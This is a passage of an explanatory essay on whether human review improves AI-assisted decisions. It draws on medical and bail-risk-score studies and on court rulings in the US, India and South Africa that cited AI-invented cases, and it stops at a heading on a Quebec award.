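Two medical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed show that catching more of an AI system's errors does not necessarily make decisions more accurate. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI system. According to calculations from the published counts, they caught 66 percent of its errors but overrode 20 percent of its correct answers, and accuracy fell from the system's 80 percent to 77 percent. In the other, 21 endoscopists assessed video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. They caught 42 percent of its errors but overrode 5.5 percent of its correct answers, and accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent.

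In all seven studies in this analysis, the doctors recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the system's, much as judges in Shenzhen reach a preliminary decision before the model drafts reasons. In the three studies where the doctors had been more accurate than the system, their final decisions were more accurate than either alone. In the four where the system had been more accurate, the doctors' final decisions were less accurate than its output.

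Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong system can discourage people from correcting it. But in all four studies, the doctors rejected more correct outputs than wrong ones, so the immediate problem was that they overrode the system too often when it was right. This explanation fits the counts at least as well.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in a much larger set of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The results are standardised differences, where about 0.5 counts as medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

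*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), one of the studies in that analysis, used the same experimental design for several tasks. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the AI alone 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI alone 73 percent, but together they reached 69 percent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

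Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, and again found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The results also varied widely between experiments, so we cannot use the averages to predict what will happen with a particular court tool.

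A court deciding whether to buy a system should compare judges who use it with judges who don't, and the average results are encouraging. But to learn whether human review protects people from the system's mistakes, the court should compare the reviewed decisions with the system's raw output. That comparison often shows that human review makes decisions less accurate.

Detecting lies, a task familiar to judges, is an example. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw the predictions of a model that was about 90 percent accurate, but only 76 percent of their own answers were right. They must have rejected at least one in seven of the model's correct predictions, even if they caught none of its errors. People are known to be bad at detecting lies, so they had little to add to the model's predictions. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can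 make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people override AI in this way because they underestimate accurate systems, prefer human judgment, and feel they should contribute something, especially if they are responsible for the result.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that people end up supervising the systems built to overcome their imperfections. Their supervision can still be useful, because a judge who is less accurate than the system overall may know an important fact that the system lacks. But such a judge should override the system selectively.

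### Better systems can leave harder errors

The example above assumed that the judge catches 40 percent of errors however good the system is. That probably overestimates human review, because an improved system may no longer make obvious mistakes, only subtle ones. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this with face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of faces from different people that four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, without revealing the algorithms' decisions.

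Reviewers missed 8.5 percent of the false matches that occurred at looser security settings, but 21 percent of those that got through stricter ones. At the strictest settings, their miss rate was almost twice as high for some algorithms as for others of similar accuracy. A court that compared these products by accuracy alone would not learn which product's errors its staff could spot more easily. The reviewers also failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult pairs, and most pairs showed different people, which may have made reviewers too ready to answer "different".

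If the judge in the 97 percent example caught 20 percent of errors instead of 40, review would correct only 6 decisions per 1,000. It would then improve accuracy only if the judge overrode fewer than 6 of the 970 correct outputs.

Seeing the system's answer may not help a reviewer find such errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing them the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5 points, which could have been due to chance.

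### Visible and hidden errors

A judge can find some errors by comparing the system's output with the case documents or with what happened at the hearing. For example, a report may list a dismissed charge as a conviction, or a summary may give the wrong date for a contract. Errors that come from the training data or the design show up only when someone compares many cases. If police searched one district far more often than another, its residents have longer arrest records for the same behaviour, and a tool trained on those records may overstate their risk.

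Whether review works can depend on what share of a system's errors are visible to the judge. For example, two systems might each be right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and the judge reviewing them might catch 60 percent of visible errors and 10 percent of hidden ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 90, of which 54 caught | 30, of which 18 caught |
| Hidden errors | 60, of which 6 caught | 120, of which 12 caught |
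| Total caught | 60 | 30 |
| Accuracy if the judge also overrides 4% of correct outputs | 87.6% | 84.6% |

The same judge, working with the same care, makes decisions more accurate than System A's alone but slightly less accurate than System B's alone. Both vendors could truthfully advertise 85 percent accuracy, and the judge could not tell from that figure, or from the cases, which system the court had bought.

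### What secrecy costs the reviewer

A judge using a closed system doesn't know the mix of its errors or when to be suspicious. Suppose the system that is right 85 percent of the time is right in only 70 percent of cases involving defendants over sixty, who account for 200 of the 1,000 cases. In every age group, the judge doubts 40 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of correct ones. If the judge overrides the system whenever in doubt, accuracy falls to 82.5 percent. But if the judge knows about the weakness and acts on doubts only in cases involving older defendants, the judge corrects 24 wrong outputs and overturns 14 correct ones. Accuracy rises to 86 percent, even though the judge is no better at spotting errors.

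Cabrera and colleagues tested this kind of information on 225 people. For certain items, some of them saw a note giving the AI's accuracy on that type of item. The notes could improve accuracy because people corrected the AI more often where it was weak and relied on it more elsewhere. The benefit depended on how obvious the errors already were and whether people could supply the right answer once they knew the AI's was wrong.

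That last condition limits what disclosure can achieve. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found that teaching people a language model's failure patterns helped them predict when it would fail, but did not make the answers they reached with the model more accurate. A person may know that a model is bad at a certain kind of problem but be unable to solve it themselves. Judges are better able to answer questions of law than to forecast behaviour.

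A model's failures may also be too scattered for people to be taught where to expect them. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem on which a model failed at least a third of the time. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, they found five such types, which accounted for 38 percent of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, they found only one, which accounted for 11 percent. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that as models improve, simple warnings cover a smaller share of the remaining errors.

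Ending secrecy can help in two ways. With test results for different types of case, a judge can see where to be careful, even if the system is opaque. Publishing a simple formula also makes some hidden errors visible. If the weights of COMPAS were public, a judge could see that a defendant's high score came mostly from his age and ask whether that made sense in his case.

### From citations to risk scores

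An output is checkable if the reviewer can verify it from independent material. In terms of the formula, checkable outputs allow a judge to catch many errors while wrongly rejecting few correct answers. Four common outputs, from the easiest to check to the hardest, are:

1. **Citations.** A judge or clerk can look up the case in a legal database. This reveals almost every invented case and hardly ever leads anyone to reject a real one, so the check is worthwhile even if the tool is right 99 percent of the time. Deciding whether the case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read it.
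2. **Summaries.** The judge can trace each statement in a summary to a page in the file. Omissions are harder to find because there is no statement to trace. To be sure that nothing important is missing, the judge has to read the whole file.
3. **Legal analysis.** A judge has the training to test each step of an argument, but must also think of the statute or counterargument that the draft leaves out. Even after careful work, two competent judges may disagree about whether the analysis is right.
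4. **Risk scores.** The judge can check the recorded facts but has nothing to compare the prediction with on the day of the decision.

Later events do not always show whether a judge was right to override a risk score. If the judge releases a defendant despite a high score, the court gets some feedback from whether the defendant is arrested again. If the judge detains a defendant despite a low score, the court gets none, because it cannot observe what the defendant would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem. A judge who wrongly overrides low scores may therefore never learn of the mistake, and a court cannot calculate the judge's error rates directly from its files. Even for people who are released, studies usually measure new arrests or convictions, and many crimes lead to neither.

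This ranking has little to do with which systems are closed: scores from the PSA come last even though its formula is public.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but a court may consider some worse than others. In the example where review lowered accuracy to 82.5 percent, the judge corrected 60 wrong decisions and changed 85 correct ones to wrong ones. If the 60 were people wrongly marked for prison and the 85 were people released who then missed a court date, many would consider the review worthwhile. Counting each corrected error twice would give a net gain, with 120 against 85. The law or the judge has to set such weights, because they can't be derived from accuracy figures.

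It also assumes that reversing a wrong answer produces a right one. That is true of yes-or-no questions, but a judge who correctly rejects a suggested sentence of four years still has to choose another, and may choose badly. A judge who departs from a risk score also does not necessarily think the prediction is wrong. Sentences are also meant to punish and deter, so a judge may accept that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend and still send him to prison.

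Many legal questions have no agreed right answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to study risk assessment partly because researchers can count missed hearings and new arrests, whereas the correctness of a legal opinion or a damages award is much harder to measure. For a draft judgment, *a*, *d* and *f* have clear values only for the parts that can be plainly wrong, such as a date, a quotation or a repealed statute.

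Accuracy is only one purpose of review. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective if it has a tangible positive effect, which can include preventing harm, promoting fairness or making decisions more accountable. In the 82.5 percent example, keeping the decision with a judge for such reasons would lead to 25 more wrong decisions per 1,000. A court that accepts those extra errors should not also describe the review as protection against error.

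## How judges respond to risk scores

A court's files show how often its judges depart from a risk score, but not whether the score influenced the decisions that match it or whether the departures were right. The best evidence on how much a score changes judges' decisions comes from two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool with nine factors and a public formula.

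### Two randomised trials

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a trial at first hearings after arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judicial officer called a commissioner (a "judge" in most articles about the trial) decides whether the arrested person must deposit cash to go free or can leave on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in only a random half of the hearings.

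Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim trial data on 1,891 first arrests. Judges who had seen the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) agreed with it in 75.5 percent of cases. Judges who had not seen it agreed in 69.9 percent, because they often reached the same view on their own. On balance, the PSA moved about 6 decisions in 100 towards its recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the trial by saying that judges who had the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, which makes it sound influential because it leaves out how often judges agreed without seeing it.

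The selective label problem makes judges' errors hard to count, because nobody can observe how people who had to pay cash would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation offers a way round this. Suppose 750 of every 1,000 people in each group would behave well. If judges with the PSA release 600 of them and judges without it release 580, they wrongly demand cash from 150 and 170 people respectively. The difference is still 20 if the true figure is 800, so the researchers don't need to know it.

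With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in error rates for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also estimated that relying on the PSA alone would have led to cash bail for more people who would have behaved well without it. The county's choice of threshold may partly explain this, since the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25 percent.

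The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), similarly describes the effect on decisions as modest. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 percent when it was not. Yet 28 percent of all people in the PSA group committed a new offence, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

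Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA may not have distinguished well between high and low risks in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect, since they estimate that it changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. Bail's small effect could explain why crime did not fall, but not why judges' error rates stayed the same, because Ben-Michael and colleagues counted errors by what people would do on a signature bond, whether or not bail would have stopped them. A weak score seems the better explanation for the error rates.

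*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer and larger trial, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Utah's judges make the first bail decision without a hearing, using the charges, the police officer's sworn statement and any criminal record they look up. In half of the cases, the judges also received the PSA.

| Share of all cases | Dane County, PSA not shown | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA not shown | Utah, PSA shown |
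|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Judges in the two courts agreed with the tool at very different rates, but showing it to them raised agreement by almost the same amount, about 6 percentage points. In Dane County, the overall use of cash bail did not change. In Utah, where judges were much stricter than the PSA, the share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18 to 24 percent.

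The case for showing judges the PSA is stronger if one considers cash bail itself more harmful, because judges who saw the PSA demanded cash less often. If one weighs the harms differently, the comparison can be inconclusive or favour judges working alone. Imai and colleagues also note that a risk score predicts what a person will do if released, not whether bail would make a difference. Two defendants may have the same high score even though bail would stop one from offending and have no effect on the other. Publishing the formula would not help a judge tell them apart.

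The results of trials like these can also depend on who takes part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigned Dane County cases to simulated judges to examine how judges' biases could shift the estimated effect.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

In July 2002, Virginia began using a risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences who had no record of violence. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk 25 percent out of prison or jail. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a points checklist, and the judge can see from a box on the cover sheet whether the defendant qualifies for an alternative punishment.

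Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared otherwise very similar defendants whose risk scores fell just below or just above the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison or jail. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, while those just above it received sentences about 23 percent longer. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44 percent of the cases where it advised an alternative.

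Judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and stricter towards people with high ones. These changes cancelled out, so incarceration did not fall overall. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending declined, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Judges may have lost interest in the score because it gave them little information. In the online appendix to their article, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) put its predictive validity at 0.58, not far above chance. Their own model, which used more data and a more advanced method, reached only 0.59. The offenders were fairly similar to each other, which made them hard to rank, and a better formula would hardly have helped.

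The appendix also compares how judges sentenced defendants with the same risk score, accounting for the sentence the state's guidelines recommended and for differences between judges. Young defendants received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older ones, and women received sentences about 12 percent shorter than men. Married people and unemployed people also received somewhat shorter sentences. Black defendants received sentences about 12.5 percent longer.

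These departures probably have different causes. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points for having been in prison or jail five or more times, but sentencing law has traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature. A judge may therefore fully accept the prediction and still give a 20-year-old a short sentence. If judges had followed every recommendation, young people's chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. There is no such legal reason to give Black defendants longer sentences, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bias may be the cause.

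Evidence from other places is similarly mixed. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts introduced risk tools. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the reviewers considered the evidence weak.

### Whose overrides are right?

To test whether overrides help, researchers have to compare a judge with the tool when both release the same share of defendants. Otherwise, a judge who releases more people than the tool would seem worse at predicting because more of them can offend. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) made this comparison using cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States.

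The city's tool recommends either release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall. Because the court assigned cases to about 60 judges roughly at random, the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to estimate how the people stricter judges detained would have behaved if released. They then asked how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if each judge had released the same number of people but chosen them by the tool's ranking.

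About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. About 10 percent of judges did better than the tool, so human review can improve on this kind of prediction.

The successful judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way, so the difference seems to lie in how they used facts outside the formula. In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also paid too much attention to out-of-state addresses,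 which predict little. After another defendant committed a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants.

These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where judges made fewer errors than the PSA, but the two settings differed. The city had tested its tool on its own population, and the tool predicted nearly as well as a much more complex model. Dane County's commissioners also heard from the lawyers before deciding. The city's judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had less chance to learn anything not in the report.

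### The case that judges make systematic mistakes

In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known argument for relying more on algorithms. They trained one model to imitate judges and another to predict misconduct directly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges detained additional people from all levels of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also tended to be too lenient with high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and too strict with low-risk people whose charge was serious.

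In simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. If this is right, many overrides would do harm. But the judges never saw the algorithm, so the study does not show how they would have used it.

Stevenson and Doleac object that such studies may overestimate judges' mistakes. A judge may release a risky teenager because she dislikes jailing teenagers, not because she misjudged the risk. Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying bail decisions, in which the law allowed judges to consider only the risks of flight and rearrest. Stevenson and Doleac reply that judges probably favor young defendants in bail decisions too, despite this restriction. Angelova and colleagues tested this possibility in the city they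 studied by comparing defendants within groups of similar age, race, education and charge. Their results hardly changed, which suggests that the judges there were predicting risk badly.

Rambachan (2024) later analyzed the same data as Kleinberg and reached a more cautious conclusion. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to judges, but it was unclear whether replacing all their decisions would.

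Judges may also use less information than expected. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a study by Dhami and Ayton, who reproduced British bail decisions with simple decision trees that used only a few facts. The paper still gives a reason to let judges override an algorithm when the data contain an error or a case is unusual. This power is narrower than the one most judges have, and the results from the mid-Atlantic city support it better than they support unlimited discretion.

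### Recommendations as protection for the judge

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's view of the risk. The public may blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but nobody is likely to notice if the judge detains someone who would have behaved well. If the judge follows a recommendation to release and the decision goes wrong, the judge can cite the recommendation in defense.

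Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent, independently of the prediction behind it. Albright concludes that the results are consistent with judges worrying less about being held liable for a mistake.

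Virginia's separate score for sex offenders may have worked the same way. It could only lengthen the sentences the guidelines allowed, by up to 300 percent. But after it was introduced, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. They did not test this directly, although judges they interviewed described political pressure.

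Judges do not offer this leniency equally. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a tool meant to reform bail in Kentucky did not increase releases overall, and that judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) had already argued from the examples of Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

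*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that scores that misrepresent risk can damage the legitimacy of the officials who rely on them. But the 23 judges and other court officials interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine*, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarised, routinely ignored the tool in question or did not know about it.

### Laboratory experiments

In laboratory experiments, many people judge the same cases, which makes their predictions easier to compare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two such experiments from 2019. In Green and Chen's, people who received a risk score made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but were still less accurate than the score alone. The score reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but affected the two groups differently when the risk was high. In the other, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants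 changed their prediction after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7 percent of cases. This does not necessarily mean that they distrusted the advice, since some of them may have agreed with it from the start.

Experiments on how people predict reoffending usually involve members of the public, who have little at stake and see a short, tidy description of each case. These experiments can also overstate how well people predict. In one well-known experiment, lay people predicted reoffending fairly well, but they learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. In experiments without this feedback, predictions were considerably worse.

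### The dispute over automation bias

Many legal writers fear automation bias among judges, and psychologists have documented it in other kinds of work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance among judges. They point out that risk tools have small effects, that judges often override them, and that the influence of Virginia's score has declined, when growing dependence would be expected to increase it.

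The evidence shows that judges do not generally do whatever these tools recommend, but it is weaker evidence against subtler kinds of overreliance. A judge who rejects the score in half of all cases may still accept it without thinking in the other half, and researchers cannot tell from an agreement rate whether the judge read the file first. They could test this by planting errors in some reports, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else, and counting how many judges notice, but none of the field studies did so.

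The recommendation itself also seems to influence judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although defendants just above and just below that line posed nearly the same risk. Judges there could see the factors behind the score, but many still reacted to the recommendation. This could be automation bias, or it could be Albright's explanation, that a judge who ignores a recommendation to detain takes a personal risk. A warning about automation bias would probably have little effect on a judge who is consciously avoiding that risk. A rule protecting judges from blame for reasonable overrides might work better.

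Selective use of risk scores may be a bigger problem than blind trust in them. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges followed or rejected the tools in ways that differed by the defendant's race. Discretion allows this selectivity, yet people who fear automation bias tend to recommend giving judges more of it.

### Why frequent overrides are not proof of good review

American courts have relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that Indiana's Supreme Court did so in *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), leaving trial judges to give risk tools "proper consideration and appropriate weight", and that Wisconsin's did much the same in *Loomis*. Judges often override the scores, which shows that they use their discretion but not whether they use it well.

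Suppose a system is right in 850 of 1,000 cases and a judge overrides 18 percent of its recommendations at random. The judge would correct 27 of the 150 errors but reverse 153 correct recommendations, so accuracy would fall from 85 to about 72 percent. A supervisor who saw only the override rate might think the judge was reviewing the recommendations actively and independently. The real judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the same overall override rate, and most did worse than the tool when they overrode it.

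The rate of disagreement can be high even when no judge has reviewed the score. In Dane County, judges' decisions differed from the PSA in 30 percent of cases when they had not seen it and in about 25 percent when they had. Most of the disagreement was therefore ordinary disagreement about bail that would have existed without the tool. In Virginia, some of the disagreement came from leniency towards young defendants, which had little to do with checking the score for errors.

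A low rate of departures from the scores is just as hard to interpret. Courts would learn more by recording why a judge departed from a score and then checking the outcomes of comparable cases, as Angelova and colleagues did. The recorded reason would at least show whether the judge found a mistake in the criminal record or disagreed with the policy behind the recommendation.

### Little evidence on closed tools

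The tools in the main field studies were open to the judges who used them:

| Study | Tool | What judges could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues; Griffin and colleagues | PSA in Dane County | The nine factors and their public weights |
| Imai and colleagues | PSA in Utah | The same, with the past events behind each factor |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Virginia's checklist | The completed worksheets and the exact score |
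| Angelova and colleagues | A mid-Atlantic city's own tool | All the factors, with training in how the scoring works |

Kleinberg and colleagues built their own model, which judges never used. None of these studies tested COMPAS or another commercial tool with secret weights. The best evidence on how judges respond to risk scores therefore comes from tools they can inspect, and any conclusion about closed tools is an inference from that evidence.

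Judges in a mid-Atlantic city were taught how a risk assessment tool calculated its scores, yet most made worse decisions when they overrode it. Disclosing how a closed tool works would therefore probably not be enough to make judges' review accurate. Publishing a formula also does not mean that judges will know it. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that Virginia's judges varied widely in how well they understood risk assessment.

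The effect of secrecy is much harder to determine. Judges might trust a secret score less and ignore it, which would limit both its benefits and its harm. They might also defer to it more, because they have no basis for an objection. In either case, a closed tool makes it harder for judges to add useful facts that the formula left out, as the successful judges in the mid-Atlantic city apparently did, because they need to know what the formula already includes. A judge who sees a COMPAS violence score can know that age counts towards it but not how heavily, and may count age again.

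None of the studies above varied how much judges knew about a tool. The closest is *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), which examined how judges respond to explanations of how a PSA score would change if the facts were different. But the PSA's formula is public, so the study does not show what happens when a vendor withholds the formula. A direct test would give all judges the same cases and scores, including some wrong scores, and show the weights to only half the judges. It would show whether knowing the weights helps judges find the errors or only makes them more confident.

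## How judges check AI-written research and drafts

Judges can look up the cases and quotations in an AI-written draft without the vendor's help. Yet since 2024, judges, a tribunal and an arbitrator on three continents have issued rulings that cite invented or misquoted cases.

### From question to signature

Text from a language model usually reaches a judgment in five steps, and review can fail at each of them.

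1. Someone types in a legal question or uploads the file. If the question assumes the wrong legal test, or the upload lacks a witness statement, the answer may be accurate and still not fit the case.
2. The model returns a list of cases, a summary or a draft. It may invent a source, attach a real quotation to the wrong case or leave out an argument.
3. A clerk, an intern or the judge edits the text into a draft ruling. From then on, nothing on the page shows which sentences came from a model, so a later reader does not know where to be suspicious.
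4. The judge reads the draft. If the conclusion seems right, the judge may test the reasoning but assume that somebody else has looked up the sources.
5. The judge signs the ruling and the court files it. If staff file the wrong version, the earlier checks count for nothing.

### Two American orders that skipped review

In July 2025, two US federal district judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. In one of the orders, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a class action by investors against CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask Neals about the order. His letter lists complaints by the defendants' lawyers that the order quoted the defendants as saying things they deny saying, credited quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of cited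 cases.

Neals (2025) said that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told staff about the ban only in person.

The other judge, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public documents from the case. According to MeriTalk, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case.

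Both judges said an early draft had gone onto the public docket before the usual rounds of review, which include citation-checking software. Neither explained how an unreviewed draft could go out as the judge's own order. If their account is right, the errors got through because nobody carried out the review, rather than because a reviewer missed them.

Neals has since put his ban in writing and added to his review procedure. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently before he receives it, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case to the final version. The printouts would probably have exposed the false quotations in Neals's opinion. They would have exposed few of the errors in Wingate's order, because those concerned the parties and the evidence. To catch such errors, the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the case file.

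A written ban is clearer than a spoken one, but it doesn't help a reviewer detect AI text from someone who ignores it. The intern had also broken the law school's rules. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought a ban was the wrong response and that courts would gain more by embracing the technology. A duty to tell the judge about any use of AI might be more useful, since it would show the reviewer where to look. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that interim guidance for the federal courts, issued on 31 July 2025, only suggests considering whether to disclose such use.

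The intern's secrecy also suggests that surveys like Northwestern's may miss some use of AI in drafting, because a judge in Neals's position would have answered in good faith that his chambers did not use it.

### Two Indian rulings

In August 2025, a trial judge in Vijayawada refused to strike out a report by a lawyer the court had appointed to inspect a disputed property. The judge cited four precedents, none of which exists. Two higher courts reproduce one of the citations with the year 1071.

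The judge later told the Andhra Pradesh High Court that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed that the cases it displayed were genuine and relevant. She searched for them in law reports and official databases only after the High Court asked her to explain, and found nothing. She would also have found nothing if she had searched before signing the order. A legal database lists the court's 2026 ruling under the wrong name, as *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority*.

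The High Court let her order stand, reasoning that a false citation is no ground for setting an order aside if the judge applied the correct legal principle correctly to the facts. The Supreme Court of India took a harsher view in a brief order of February 2026, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). It said that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct and not merely an error. It agreed to examine the matter and told the trial court not to rely on the inspection report in the meantime.

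Another Indian case suggests that an appeal does not reliably catch such errors. In August 2024, a company tribunal in Mumbai admitted a bank's insolvency application against a firm that had guaranteed a loan. The appeal tribunal upheld the order a year later and named six of the same precedents. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India looked up all six. Three of the citations did not exist. Two led to the right case, but the paragraph quoted from it was invented. The last had both a wrong citation and an invented paragraph. A reviewer who checked only that each case exists would have passed at least two of the six.

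The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings and called a decision based on such material "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material had affected the outcome.

### A school dispute in Johannesburg

In *FJL v TGO*, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits temporarily, ruled that the children should stay at the private school. In March 2026, the judge refused the father permission to appeal and ordered that the ruling take effect even if the father applied to a higher court.

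The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) refers to 11 discrepancies in this second judgment but lists 12 numbered entries in a table. Eight entries give a wrong or conflicting reference for a real case, and three contain quotations that are wrong or come from another case. Only one case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", is entirely fictitious, but the acting judge cited it in five paragraphs. In some places he wrote that the mother's junior counsel had supplied the references, but both sides agreed that she had not.

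The father's lawyers listed the errors in a note shortly before the appeal hearing. The senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed them, as did a court researcher at the request of Justice Ingrid Opperman, one of the three appeal judges. All three judges upheld the order, and two found it unnecessary to discuss AI. Opperman wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the Lubbe case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. He had not yet had a chance to answer, and she thought it improper to ask him in private. She referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers.

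Her caution seems right. Most of the discrepancies are mistakes a tired person could make, such as copying the wrong volume number or pasting a quotation under the wrong heading. An invented case is harder to explain without AI. But the cause makes little difference to a reviewer, since the same search exposes both kinds of error.

Opperman decided the father's appeal afresh using real authorities, instead of sending the case back, and came to the same result as the acting judge. She added that she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court if she had been able to conclude that the true decision-maker was a machine. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026), the South African lawyer Dario Milo calls her opinion the leading judicial discussion of the subject in the common-law world.

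### The Quebec award

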